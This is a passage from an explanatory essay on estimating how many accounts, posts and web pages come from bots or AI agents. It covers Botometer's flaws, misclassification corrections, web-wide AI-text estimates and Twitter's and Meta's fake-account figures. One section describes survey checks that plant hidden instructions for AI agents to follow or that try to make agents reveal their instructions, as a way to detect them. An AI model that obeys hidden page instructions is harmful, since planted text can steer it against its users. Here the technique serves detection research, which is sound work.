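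### Coordination between accounts

Forty comments from one person's agents might each look human, so detectors of coordination compare accounts with one another. The analyst chooses a trace that accounts might share, such as the same link, similar wording or posts within the same few minutes, and connects pairs of accounts that share it more often than chance would explain. Groups with unusually many connections are suspect. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* recommends looking for dense clusters that differ from ordinary social networks and for simultaneous bursts of activity.

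*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* notes that such bursts can come from automated scheduling or from coordinated human trolls. They can also come from a trade union that asks its members to post at noon. Coordination is therefore weak evidence of automation. This kind of detector also has much less to detect when agents word every post differently and seldom interact.

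A closely related task, tested at large scale on Wikipedia, is detecting sockpuppets, which are extra accounts that an editor runs in secret. They are a small-scale form of Sybil attack. Yang and colleagues classified 3.3 million accounts, 4.0% of them known sockpuppets, with 98.7% accuracy. Labeling every account as not a sockpuppet would have been 96.0% accurate. Their method caught 74.5% of the sockpuppets with a precision of 91%, so it missed about 34,000 and wrongly flagged about 10,000 other accounts.

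Their paper compares the 98.7% with 77.5% for the best earlier method, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because always choosing the more common label scored only 65.6% in the earlier test. The labels are also incomplete. They come from Wikipedia's public investigations, so uncaught sockpuppets are labeled as innocent editors, and some of the 10,000 flags counted as wrong may be correct.

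Even so, the result doesn't show how many people were behind the accounts. The dataset doesn't record which sockpuppets belonged to the same editor, and Yang and colleagues classify each account separately.

### Challenge tests

A CAPTCHA sets visitors a task that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the squares of a photograph that contain a bus. The website lets in those who answer correctly. Some newer versions judge the visitor's browser and movements first and set a task only in doubtful cases. Questionnaires have similar checks.

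CAPTCHAs depend on a gap between what people and software can do, and AI models that read images and operate a browser have narrowed that gap. Judging a particular CAPTCHA requires knowing the share of people who fail it, which is its false-positive rate, and the share of current agents that pass. Both change as agents improve and designers respond, so old measurements are of little use.

Even a reliable CAPTCHA would confirm only that a person was present at the moment of the test. That person can then hand the account to an agent, and one person can pass the test many times. Someone with poor eyesight may fail and give up, so the site loses a real participant without recording the loss.

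Researchers have nevertheless used CAPTCHAs to decide which accounts are human. According to Hays and colleagues, part of the human group in the Cresci-2015 benchmark consists of people who followed a research project's account and completed a CAPTCHA. This was a reasonable way to label accounts a decade ago, but it would be riskier today because any agent that passed would be labeled human, and later detectors trained on those labels would tend to classify similar agents as human too.

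Some platforms have started charging fees, which don't detect bots but make each false account more expensive. X, formerly Twitter, introduced a small fee for new accounts in certain regions under the name "Not A Bot".

### Botometer and its critics

Most research on how many bots there are on Twitter has relied on Botometer. The tool began in 2014 as BotOrNot, and its developers at Indiana University released further versions until 2020. It used over 1,000 features covering an account's profile, friends, content, sentiment, network and timing. A researcher entered an account's name and received a score between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 5 on the public website, with higher scores for more bot-like accounts.

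Botometer was free, easy to use and backed by published research. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found 918 works on Google Scholar that mentioned it. One was a 2018 Pew study, which estimated that automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. Another concluded that bots had posted 19% of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election.

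Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the third version of Botometer on accounts whose status was mostly obvious: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots that openly described themselves as bots, and a labelled set from Botometer's developers. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. They then weighted the sample so that bots made up 15% of it, the developers' estimate of the share on Twitter.

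At the 0.76 cut-off that an earlier study of German parties used, precision was 59% and sensitivity was 20%. With German politicians as the human group, precision fell to 24% and sensitivity to 10%.

The false-positive rates behind these results work out at about 2.5% for the whole sample and 5.6% for the German one, which is not especially high. Precision was poor because people outnumbered bots by almost six to one and the tool found so few of the bots. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots also scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others, so a study might have counted different bots if it had collected its data on a different day.

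*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) also challenged this research. According to Hays and colleagues, Gallwitz and Kreil checked accounts by hand and found that popular datasets had labelled many people as bots.

Botometer's developers had made some of these points themselves. They warned in their first paper that its accuracy figure overstated future performance because the training data were old, and their website advised against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. They released a fourth version in 2020. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that it was better overall, but thought the training data for other languages were still inadequate.

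The developers also replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one who might fit, because her Facebook posts appeared on Twitter automatically. Most of the others had hardly been active. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser are more convincing on this point. The 20% sensitivity they reported is a weaker criticism, since 0.76 is a strict cut-off and a lower one would have caught more bots but also wrongly flagged more humans.

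Botometer can no longer track current activity on X. Since June 2024, it has returned stored scores that a simpler model calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation from OSoMe, the group that runs the service. Users can also calculate new scores from data they supply, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, but few outsiders have such data. The archive has no scores for accounts opened since June 2023.

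### How the cut-off changes the answer

The cut-off score a researcher chooses determines how many accounts are classified as bots, from all of them to none. Published studies have used quite different cut-offs. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's weighted sample, a cut-off of 0.76 flags about 5% of accounts, although 15% are bots.

Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, used Botometer to estimate how many of the accounts that had endorsed false claims about cancer between 2011 and 2021 were bots. Earlier studies had set the cut-off for classing an account as a bot at values from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, so Karami and colleagues counted the bots at every 0.1 step in that range and averaged the sixteen results. By this measure, 48.5% of the accounts were bots, and they produced 59.1% of the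 activity.

Averaging across cut-offs prevents authors from picking whichever one suits their argument. But the average isn't an estimate of prevalence, because the errors in the sixteen counts may not cancel out. It also depends on the range of cut-offs used in earlier studies. If they had used values from 3 to 4.5, the same scores would have given a lower share. It seems safer to read the 48.5% as a description of how these accounts scored on Botometer than as the proportion that were automated.

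A third of the accounts had no score, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. If bots were more common among the suspended accounts, the true share of bots could be higher than the share among the scored accounts.

The study's main conclusion depends on the same bot labels. Karami and colleagues found that three kinds of action by Twitter, such as suspending accounts and labelling posts, each reduced the number of bots spreading cancer misinformation by 72% to 87%, with no significant effect on the number of people. If many of the "bots" were people with high bot scores, part of that reduction was a drop in the number of people spreading misinformation.

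### How well people recognise AI accounts

Human judgement affects even automated measurements, because people labelled many of the accounts that detectors learn from. Hays and colleagues note that labellers tend to agree with one another, but found no robust evidence that their labels are correct. They also cite research showing that people are more likely to call an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions. A detector trained on such labels could learn the same bias.

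Rauchfleisch and Kaiser report that crowdworkers have done badly with more sophisticated bots, but they believe experienced researchers can still identify these bots by combining software with close examination of each account. Their belief concerned bots in 2020, and they had not tested it on accounts run by language models.

In a more recent test by Surfshark, a company that sells security software, 1,722 participants tried to pick out the AI accounts in a simulation of social media. They recognised 50.2% of the hostile AI accounts but only 38% of the friendly, reasonable ones, according to 김 (2026), in *SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다*, a report in South Korea's Electronic Times.

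Both figures are sensitivities, and they mean little without the share of real people whom participants took for bots. Someone who tossed a coin for each account would catch half of the AI ones. The gap between hostile and friendly accounts may arise because hostile bots write less convincingly, or because participants suspect anyone who is unpleasant, which would fit the research on labellers. Either way, the pattern is worrying for anyone who reads comments as a sign of public opinion. Luis Costa, who leads research at Surfshark, points out that accounts which politely agree with real users can make a minority view look like the majority's.

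### Who gets flagged by mistake

Detectors are particularly likely to mistake quiet users for bots, as happened with the inactive German politicians. Low activity gives a detector little data and is also typical of fake followers. Katyal divided the test accounts into four groups by number of posts, and the history classifier was weakest on the quietest group. It rated a random bot as more bot-like than a random person 95.7% of the time in that group, compared with 99.6% in its best group.

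Language also affects accuracy. Botometer's precision on the German accounts was less than half its overall precision. Katyal, citing Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues, warns that false positives can disproportionately affect people who don't speak English or who use minority dialects. Retraining may make this worse. Some developers train a detector on its own labels for new accounts, which can reinforce its mistakes about small groups.

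Most benchmarks require each account to be labeled either "bot" or "human", but some accounts fit neither. For example, five people may write for a university's account while a program posts its press releases. Hays and colleagues mention semi-automated and institutional accounts as cases where both labels may be wrong.

A few hundred wrong flags may be tolerable for a platform removing spam, provided that people can appeal. They do more damage to a measurement of participation, because deleting flagged accounts changes whose views are counted. A resident who joined the council's forum last week, writes in her second language and has posted once looks like a bot on most of the measures in this section, but she could be the kind of person the council most wanted to hear from.

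## Turning flagged cases into an estimated share

A detector that misses some agents and wrongly flags some people can still give a good estimate of how many agents there are, as long as the analyst knows how often it makes each mistake. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease, and most of the methods below come from them. The work has five steps:

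1. Draw a probability sample, in which every account or post has a known chance of selection.
2. Run the detector on the sample at one fixed cut-off.
3. Measure the detector's two error rates on cases of known origin.
4. Correct the flagged share for those errors.
5. Report an interval that allows for chance in both the sample and the error rates.

No later step can correct a bad sample. If a council runs its detector only on comments that staff found suspicious, it learns only about those comments. Not every account or comment needs the same chance of being selected, though. A forum with 100 busy accounts and 900 quiet ones could check every busy account and one in nine of the quiet ones, then count each quiet account in the sample nine times.

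### Deriving the correction

Let *q* be the share of the sample that the detector flags. As before, π is the true non-human share, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The flags come from two groups, the agents that the detector catches and the people it wrongly flags:

*q* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

The right-hand side equals *f* + π(*s* − *f*). Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by (*s* − *f*) gives the correction:

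π = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The analyst first subtracts *f* from the flagged share, because a sample with no agents would still have a flagged share of *f*. The analyst then divides the result by *s* − *f*, which is how much replacing a person with an agent raises the chance of a flag.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that it fails when *s* equals *f*, because a detector that flags agents and people equally often provides no information about how many agents there are.

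Katyal's account-history classifier has a sensitivity of 0.882 and a false-positive rate of 0.034. If 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, it flags 441 of the 500 bots and 323 of the 9,500 people. The 764 flagged accounts are 7.6% of the total, and only 58% of them are bots. Correcting the flagged share for these error rates gives (0.0764 − 0.034) / (0.882 − 0.034) = 0.05, the true share. The correction doesn't show which of the 764 accounts are bots, so it can't help a moderator decide whom to ban.

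Precision changes with prevalence, so multiplying the flagged share by the precision from the detector's test can give a wrong estimate. In Katyal's test set, 43% of all accounts and 95% of flagged accounts were bots. Applying that 95% to a flagged share of 7.6% gives 7.2%, nearly 50% higher than the true share. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over better to a new population, although they can change too.

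The correction can also give impossible answers. If the same classifier flagged 2% of a sample, the estimated share would be −1.7%. One such result may be due to chance, and analysts usually report it as zero. If it keeps happening, the assumed false-positive rate is probably too high for the people in the sample.

### How wide the interval should be

Suppose the classifier flags 7.6% of a sample of 5,000 accounts. If we account only for sampling error, a 95% interval for the true share of bots runs from about 4.1% to 5.9%. But Katyal measured the false-positive rate on only 416 people and the sensitivity on 314 bots. Including the uncertainty in those two rates widens the interval to between 2.9% and 7.1%.

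More than 80% of the variance in this example comes from the false-positive rate. Running the classifier on every account on the platform would barely narrow the interval, which would still run from about 3% to 7%. Measuring the false-positive rate on 4,000 people would narrow it to between 3.9% and 6.1%. So when agents are rare, it makes sense to spend money finding more accounts that certainly belong to people.

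A weak detector widens the interval further. Katyal's content classifier wrongly flagged 13% of people and missed 32% of bots. With those error rates, the same sample would give an interval from zero to about 11%.

Many published intervals leave out this second source of uncertainty. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* looked at four standard ways of calculating one, and three of them treat the error rates as exactly known. The fourth, by Rogan and Gladen themselves, allows for uncertain error rates but relies on an approximation that performs poorly. (The intervals above use a similar approximation, so they are rough.)

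Alternatively, the analyst can resample, drawing many new samples at random from the original sample and from the labelled test cases, and repeating the correction each time. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used this method when measuring how often AI models endorse authoritarian statements, with other AI models judging the answers. It estimated that 52% of the free-form answers from one model, EuroLLM 9B, were authoritarian, with an interval from 33% to 100%. A narrower interval that ignored the judges' errors would have been misleading.

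### Two numbers called the false-positive rate

An analyst can easily use the wrong number for *f*, which makes the correction badly wrong. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model search 44,588 Moltbook posts for private information about the agents' owners. The model was flagging private information, not bots, but the arithmetic is the same. It flagged 6,220 posts with high confidence. Two of the researchers checked 376 of these, found that 45 had been wrongly flagged, and reported a "false positive rate" of 12.0%.

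That 12% is the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus the precision. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flagged, and there were far more harmless posts than flags. Luo and colleagues also checked samples of the medium-confidence flags and of the unflagged posts, so it is possible to estimate the full table:

| | Posts | Estimated disclosures | Estimated harmless posts |
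|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence flag | 6,220 | 5,476 | 744 |
| Medium-confidence flag | 3,381 | 1,992 | 1,389 |
| No flag | 34,987 | 582 | 34,405 |
| Total | 44,588 | 8,050 | 36,538 |

If only high-confidence flags count, as in the paper's main analysis, the false-positive rate is 2.0% (744 of 36,538). The paper's "false negative rate" of 1.7% has the same problem, because it is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. The high-confidence flags missed about 32% of all disclosures.

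The estimated true share is 8,050 of 44,588 posts, or 18%, compared with the 14% that the model flagged with high confidence. An analyst who mistakenly put the paper's 12.0% and 1.7% into the correction would get about 2%. Luo and colleagues used the 12% figure correctly, reversing that share of the high-confidence flags to simulate the effect of errors on their results. They also described their choice of high-confidence flags as conservative, which the table supports.

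The table also shows another way to estimate a share, by checking some flagged and some unflagged cases by hand and adding up the results. This method needs no outside test set, but it is imprecise when misses are rare. The 582 missed disclosures are an extrapolation from six posts, and the real number could plausibly be from about 200 to 1,250. The method also requires checkers who can recognise the right answer. A careful reader can usually tell whether a post reveals somebody's job, but not whether a person wrote it.

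### When sensitivity falls unnoticed

A classifier's error rates go out of date. Suppose new agents appear that are harder to catch, and the classifier's sensitivity falls from 0.882 to 0.40 without anyone noticing. If 20% of accounts are now bots, the classifier flags 8% of all accounts correctly and 2.7% wrongly, for a total of 10.7%. An analyst who applies the old correction would report that 8.6% of accounts are bots.

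With these numbers, the reported share will always be about 43% of the true one. If bots made up 9% of accounts a year earlier, when the old sensitivity still held, the analyst would report a slight fall even though the true share had more than doubled. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the flagged share alone, because a true share of 8.6% with the old sensitivity would also produce 10.7%.

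If the false-positive rate rose unnoticed from 3.4% to 6%, a forum with no agents would have an estimated agent share of 3.1%. Drift in the false-positive rate is therefore a bigger worry than drift in sensitivity when agents are rare, but a smaller one when they are common.

### Old text as a human control

AI-text detectors can be tested on the large supply of human text written before capable language models existed. If a forum has kept its posts from 2019, nearly every flag a detector raises on them is a mistake, so the share of posts flagged is the false-positive rate for that forum's users.

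Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested their main detector on 30 snapshots of the web from 2019 to 2021. They had set it to flag 1% of the human text in standard test collections. In the snapshots, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Some of these false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

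They also checked that humans had written the old pages. A commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged.

Assuming a false positive rate of 1% when the rate for bilingual pages is 28.5% would badly distort an estimate. If the detector caught 72% of AI pages, a set of bilingual pages with no AI text would appear to be 39% AI. Analysts can avoid this by measuring error rates separately for each kind of page or account and correcting each group by its own rates.

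Old text used as a control can't be used to measure a detector's sensitivity. People may also write differently now, partly because they read so much AI text, and that could make their writing look more like a model's. Old text also doesn't work as a control for bots in general, because a post from 2019 predates ChatGPT but could easily have come from a spam script.

### Planted agents

To measure a detector's sensitivity, researchers need cases they know are not human. They can create some by sending their own agents through the same forum, survey or comment form. The share of these cases that the detector flags is its sensitivity to those agents.

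*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a test of this kind on an online survey. One type of check told any agent reading the page to include a particular word in its answer, with the instruction hidden, for example, in tiny, almost white text. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that these hidden instructions tend to catch simpler agents, while checks that try to make an agent reveal its own instructions work better against advanced ones.

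Planting agents in a survey measures a check's sensitivity only to the kinds planted. Suppose a check catches 90% of simple agents and 30% of advanced ones. A researcher who plants equal numbers of each will measure a sensitivity of 60%. If nine in ten of the unplanted agents are advanced, the true sensitivity is 36%, and the corrected share will be far too low. Reporting sensitivity separately for each kind is more honest, but the researcher still doesn't know the real mix. The agents caught in the survey are a poor guide to it, because they include too few of the kinds that usually escape.

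Operators who are paid to avoid detection will try harder than most researchers do, so it seems safest to treat a detector's sensitivity to planted agents as an upper estimate of its sensitivity to operators' agents, unless the researchers seriously tried to evade the detector.

The same method can test human judges. For *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024), 315 people each labelled 1,000 social media accounts as bots or people, along with 20 unmarked accounts of known type. The researchers kept the 300 people who got more than 80% of the known accounts right, and their average score on those accounts was 93.75%. This probably overstates their accuracy on the whole dataset, because the researchers used the same 20 accounts to select the labellers and to measure their accuracy. Agreement among labellers was also only moderate, which suggests that the known accounts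 were easier than most.

### A second detector

A second detector can help when labelled AI cases are scarce. Suppose two detectors check 10,000 posts, and neither ever flags a person's post by mistake. The first flags 800 posts, the second flags 500, and 400 posts appear in both sets. The first detector caught 400 of the second's 500 AI posts, so its sensitivity appears to be 80%. Its 800 flags then imply about 1,000 AI posts in total. The same idea applies when there are false positives, but the arithmetic is more complicated. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers similar methods for diseases that have no perfect test.

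The calculation assumes that the detectors' mistakes are independent, meaning that the second detector is no more likely to miss an AI post that the first missed than any other AI post. If the forum held another 1,000 posts from a new model that neither detector could recognise, the estimate would still be 1,000.

Visokay and colleagues tested this assumption on their two detectors. Of 1.77 million old English-language pages, both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so their false positives were independent. Their misses were correlated, at 0.18 to 0.48 across three collections of AI-written or co-written text, so some AI text is hard to detect. They left Pangram 4 out of the main analysis because it comes from the same developer as their main detector and tends to miss the same texts, so using both would have counted much of the same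 evidence twice.

### Bounds when sensitivity is unknown

When nobody has a credible figure for sensitivity, setting *s* = 1 in the correction still gives the lowest true share that fits the data, (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f*), because sensitivity can't exceed 100%. In the example where sensitivity fell unnoticed, the classifier flagged 10.7% of accounts, so at least 7.6% must be bots if the false-positive rate is still 3.4%.

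An upper bound requires an assumption about the smallest share of bots the detector could be catching. If the analyst is confident that it catches at least 30%, the true share of bots is at most 27.5%. The range of 7.6% to 27.5% is wide, but it contains the true share of 20%, while the precise-looking estimate of 8.6% was far too low. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds when both error rates are only partly known.

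Even wide bounds can disprove a specific claim. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) used them early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested, those tested were not typical, and the accuracy of the tests was unknown. The bounds were narrow enough to rule out the idea, popular at the time, that the infection was no deadlier than flu. Similarly, a lower bound of 7.6% on a platform's share of bots would refute its claim that the share was under 5%.

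### A model case: AI text on the web

Visokay and colleagues combined most of these methods in October 2026 to estimate how many web pages contain text that an AI model wrote or edited. They used 71 snapshots from Common Crawl, a web archive, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, from about 506,000 domains.

Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by how well other important sites link to them. The top tier has about 900 domains per snapshot, including Wikimedia and the European Union's site. A simple random sample would have included few of these, so they included them all, drew random samples of domains from the other tiers, and then sampled pages within each domain. As a result, the top tier supplied nearly a fifth of the English-only pages from the older snapshots, although it holds about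 4% of eligible pages. They corrected for this by weighting each group of pages by its estimated size on the web.

The main detector, an open version of Pangram, was trained on labelled examples and scored every page. The second, Binoculars, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models and scored only pages with some English. Visokay and colleagues estimated false-positive rates from the old snapshots and sensitivities from collections of AI text, leaving out any collection that overlapped with a detector's training data. Including those texts would have raised the main detector's apparent sensitivity on fully AI-written English from 0.73 to 0.90 and lowered the estimated share by about a fifth.

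The analysts put all this into a Bayesian model. They start with a range of plausible values for each unknown (the share of AI pages in every group and the error rates of both detectors) and calculate which combinations fit the observed flags. The result is a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. The model allows error rates to differ between groups of pages and to shift once after 2021.

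| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All eligible pages | 23.6% (22.9–24.4%) |
| English only | 32.8% (32.2–33.4%) |
| No English | 17.0% (15.4–18.4%) |
| .com | 29.5% (28.7–30.2%) |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Best-connected tier of domains | 11.6% (11.2–11.9%) |
| Least-connected tier of domains | 27.5% (26.5–28.4%) |

The share had also grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 over the previous two years. The two least-connected tiers, which include small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, accounted for almost four-fifths of the increase since 2021.

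The English-only figure is more than three times the uncorrected 10% that Pew reported for English pages in a July 2026 snapshot. Part of the gap exists because Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text from the denominator. They calculate that their main detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages, which is still above Pew's figure.

The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% is probably too narrow. Visokay and colleagues reran the analysis under 16 other sets of assumptions. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in the 14 versions that allowed both the error rates and the share of AI pages to change over time. It rose to 27.7% when the error rates stayed fixed after 2021, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial, they let the error rates drift continually instead of shifting once, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on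 how much drift they allowed. They couldn't tell from the data whether the error rates shifted once or drifted continually, because a rising flagged share can mean more AI text or more false alarms, and there is no human-only text from after 2021 to separate the two.

The second detector, Binoculars, helped less than planned. It caught 34% to 73% of the AI text in the test collections, but on recent web pages it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages the main detector flagged. By the model's estimate, it is close to chance at telling AI pages from human ones. The 24% estimate therefore rests largely on one detector and on the assumption that its error rates changed only once. The differences between groups look more secure. In all 14 versions, the estimated AI share was well above that of .gov and .edu pages for .com pages, and higher in the least-connected tier than in the best-connected one.

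### AI text and absent people

Like Pew's figures, the 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited, so it isn't an estimate of the share of pages without a human author. One of the test collections contains 258 essays and scientific texts that recruited authors wrote together with a language model. The main detector correctly flagged 94% of them, even though every text had a human author.

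The same formula as before relates the share of AI text to the share of agents, π. Suppose that a detector of AI text makes no mistakes, that every agent posts AI text, and that a share *h* of the people taking part use AI to write or edit. The share of comments with AI text is then π + (1 − π)*h*. If 24% of a council's comments contain AI text and 20% of real residents used AI, 5% of the comments came from agents. That estimate rises to 24% if no residents used AI and falls to zero if 24% of them did.

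Real people who use AI to write their comments are false positives in an estimate of the non-human share. Comments from 2019 can't be used to measure how often the detector flags these people, because nobody was drafting with ChatGPT then. An analyst who corrected a council's figures using only those comments would count residents who polished their letters with AI as agents. The correction requires a current group of people who certainly took part, such as residents the council has contacted individually, to measure how often the detector flags them.

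The web study also leaves out much of what public bodies want to count. It excludes short, standalone comments and reviews, as well as most large social networks, which crawlers can't reach. When a long comment thread appears, the detector scores the whole page as one document, so a thread with forty residents and one agent would get a single result.

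## Checking a platform's own count of real users

Crawlers can't reach most large social networks, so studies of the open web reveal little about who uses them. The companies that run them know far more, and some estimate how many of their users are fake. High user counts help these companies sell advertising and shares, so outsiders have good reason to ask how they make these estimates.

### Reviewing a sample from inside

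The company decides which accounts count as active, and trained staff judge whether each account in a random sample of them is false. The share they judge false is the estimate for all active accounts. Twitter's *Correspondence with SEC* (2022), a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the company, now called X, did this with thousands of accounts every quarter. Several reviewers judged each account separately, using public information and data that only Twitter held.

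The private data can reveal links between accounts that outsiders can't see. Suppose forty accounts list different home towns and support different football clubs. They look like strangers to an outsider, but a reviewer inside the company might find that they all registered on one device within an hour, with phone numbers from the same rental service. Twitter's reviewers looked at network addresses, phone numbers, location and behaviour, according to Outlook Business' *Twitter Says It Removes 1 Million Spam Accounts A Day*.

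None of these signals is conclusive. Thousands of students can share a university's network address, and a family can share a tablet. An operator who rents phone numbers and home internet connections in many places can make forty accounts look unrelated, even to someone with access to the platform's internal data.

Outsiders can see profiles, posts and follower lists, but not devices, phone numbers, accounts that only read, or which accounts the company counted as active on a given day. Paying for data doesn't necessarily help. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (Akimitsu and Hounyo, 2026) used commercial data on what Twitter users wrote about US-listed companies. It estimated how many accounts posted repeatedly about the same stock in a day from the vendor's totals, such as the number of distinct accounts per tweet. The data did not separate automated posts from the rest, so the paper's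 model combines any effect of bots with two unrelated factors in a single constant.

### Twitter's 5%

Years before its claim about false accounts became famous, Twitter estimated that they made up less than 5% of its 215 million monthly active users. It gave that figure in 2013 as it prepared to sell shares, according to Business Insider's *Twitter Admits 5% Of Its 'Users' Are Fake*. In May 2022 it gave the same ceiling for 229 million "monetizable daily active users", as The Star's *Twitter estimates spam, fake accounts comprise less than 5% of users* (2022) reported. The Information defined that term as "people, organizations, or other accounts" that logged in on a given day and could see advertisements. The ceiling had stayed the same for almost nine years, although it now applied to a different population. A ceiling is also a weaker claim than a specific estimate, since 1% and 4.9% would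 both satisfy it.

Outsiders had challenged Twitter's figure before. In written questions from the US Senate, which Twitter (2018) answered, Senator Mark Warner cited researchers who thought up to 15% of accounts, or 48 million, were automated. Twitter had long maintained that the share was much lower.

In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. He soon said the deal was on hold until he saw proof of the company's 5% figure for false accounts, and proposed checking 100 random followers of Twitter's own account. If five of the 100 had been false, the 95% interval would have run from about 2% to 11%, and it would have applied to that account's followers, not to Twitter's daily users. Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, replied that outsiders couldn't reproduce the company's estimate without its private data. In July Musk's lawyers wrote that Twitter was greatly understating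 the problem and tried to cancel the purchase. Twitter sued to enforce it.

Musk's side then ran Botometer on accounts in Twitter's stream of public posts and reported that a third were false or spam. The audience research firms SparkToro and Followerwonk had published an estimate of 19.4% in May. These two figures and Twitter's own each describe a different population, so they do not necessarily conflict.

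| Source | Accounts covered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Logged in that day and able to see ads | Breaches of its rules on spam and manipulation | Under 5% |
| Botometer's developers, 2017 | English-language accounts posting about once a day or more | Automated accounts | 9–15% |
| SparkToro and Followerwonk | Public accounts that had posted in the past 90 days | Accounts with several spam-like public features | 19.4% |
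| Musk's lawyers | Accounts visible in public posts during one week | High Botometer scores | 33% |

Most people who log in to a social network on a given day read without posting. Suppose 100 accounts log in, five of them false, and 25 accounts post, including all five false ones. False accounts are then 5% of daily users but 20% of those who post. Twitter could therefore have been right about the share of false accounts among daily users while its critics were right about the share among accounts that post.

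Musk's lawyers tried to allow for this and estimated that about 10% of daily users were fake. Their figure still depended on Botometer, whose errors are large enough to account for much of the difference. Two data firms Musk had hired produced preliminary estimates of 11% and 5.3%, which Twitter's lawyers revealed at a hearing in September. Musk completed the purchase in October at the agreed price, before the trial, so no court decided who was right.

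### Why a bigger sample would not have helped

Musk's lawyers also complained that Twitter reviewed only 100 accounts a day, a minute fraction of its users. That is about 9,000 a quarter, which is plenty for estimating the share of false accounts. If reviewers judge 5% of 9,000 randomly chosen accounts to be false, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 9,000), or 0.23 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 4.5% to 5.5%. The interval would be almost the same width if Twitter had ten times as many users.

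The reviewers' own mistakes could matter far more than sampling error. If they find 450 false accounts among the 9,000 but miss another 450 that look genuine, the true share is 10%, far outside the interval around their 5% estimate. Reviewing 90,000 accounts would narrow the interval to about 0.14 points either way, but it would still be centred on 5%.

| Share of false accounts that reviewers catch | True share if they judge 5% to be false |
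|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 70% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 16.7% |

The table assumes that reviewers never reject a genuine account. If they caught every false account but also rejected 1% of genuine ones, the true share of false accounts would be 4.0%. The same correction applies to any imperfect detector.

Having several people review each account reduces errors from carelessness. If two reviewers each independently miss 30% of false accounts, both miss only 9%. But if a false account has a clean phone number, an ordinary network address and plausible posts, every reviewer sees the same misleading evidence and they will probably all pass it. You can't tell from their agreement how many such accounts there are. Twitter's letter didn't estimate how many false accounts its reviewers missed, and asking for that estimate would have been a better challenge than attacking the sample size.

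Even a perfect review would not have measured the non-human share, because Twitter called an account false or spam if it broke one or more rules on spam and platform manipulation. The account of a person who sent spam by hand could count as false, while an account run by an AI agent that kept to the rules would not.

### False accounts and duplicate accounts

A person with a work account and a private one has a duplicate account, even if neither is fake. Twitter allowed this and counted each active account separately, so its daily user figure never measured how many people used it.

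Duplicate accounts also led Twitter to overcount its daily users. Reviewing individual accounts would not have caught the error, because every account involved could have belonged to a real person. In March 2019 Twitter let people link their accounts and switch between them. From then on, any action on the main account made all the linked accounts count as active. Twitter's data scientists noticed the error three years later, while looking into new features. The company calculated that it had added less than 1% to daily users in each quarter it could check.

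Meta tries to count people rather than accounts. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) explains how it estimates daily active people, meaning those who use at least one of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Machine learning models group accounts that seem to belong to the same person, using signals such as device information, network addresses and user names, and Meta checks the models against user surveys. Meta puts the error at around 3% of its daily total of more than three billion people, which is about 100 million.

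Meta then estimates what percentage of these "people" consist only of accounts it believes are meant for breaking its terms, including bots and spam. Its estimate for the last quarter of 2025 was less than 5%. This figure is the most informative of the recent ones because it covers accounts that remained on the platform, but its definition leaves out much of what a moderator would want to know.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people each have one genuine account, and one of them also runs 20 fakes. Counting accounts gives 120, of which 17% are false. If Meta's models correctly group the 20 fakes with their owner, Meta counts 100 people and no false ones, because the owner has a genuine account. If the models miss the connection, Meta overstates the number of people, counting 120, of whom 17% are false. Even the correct count of 100 doesn't measure how much of the conversation came from fakes.

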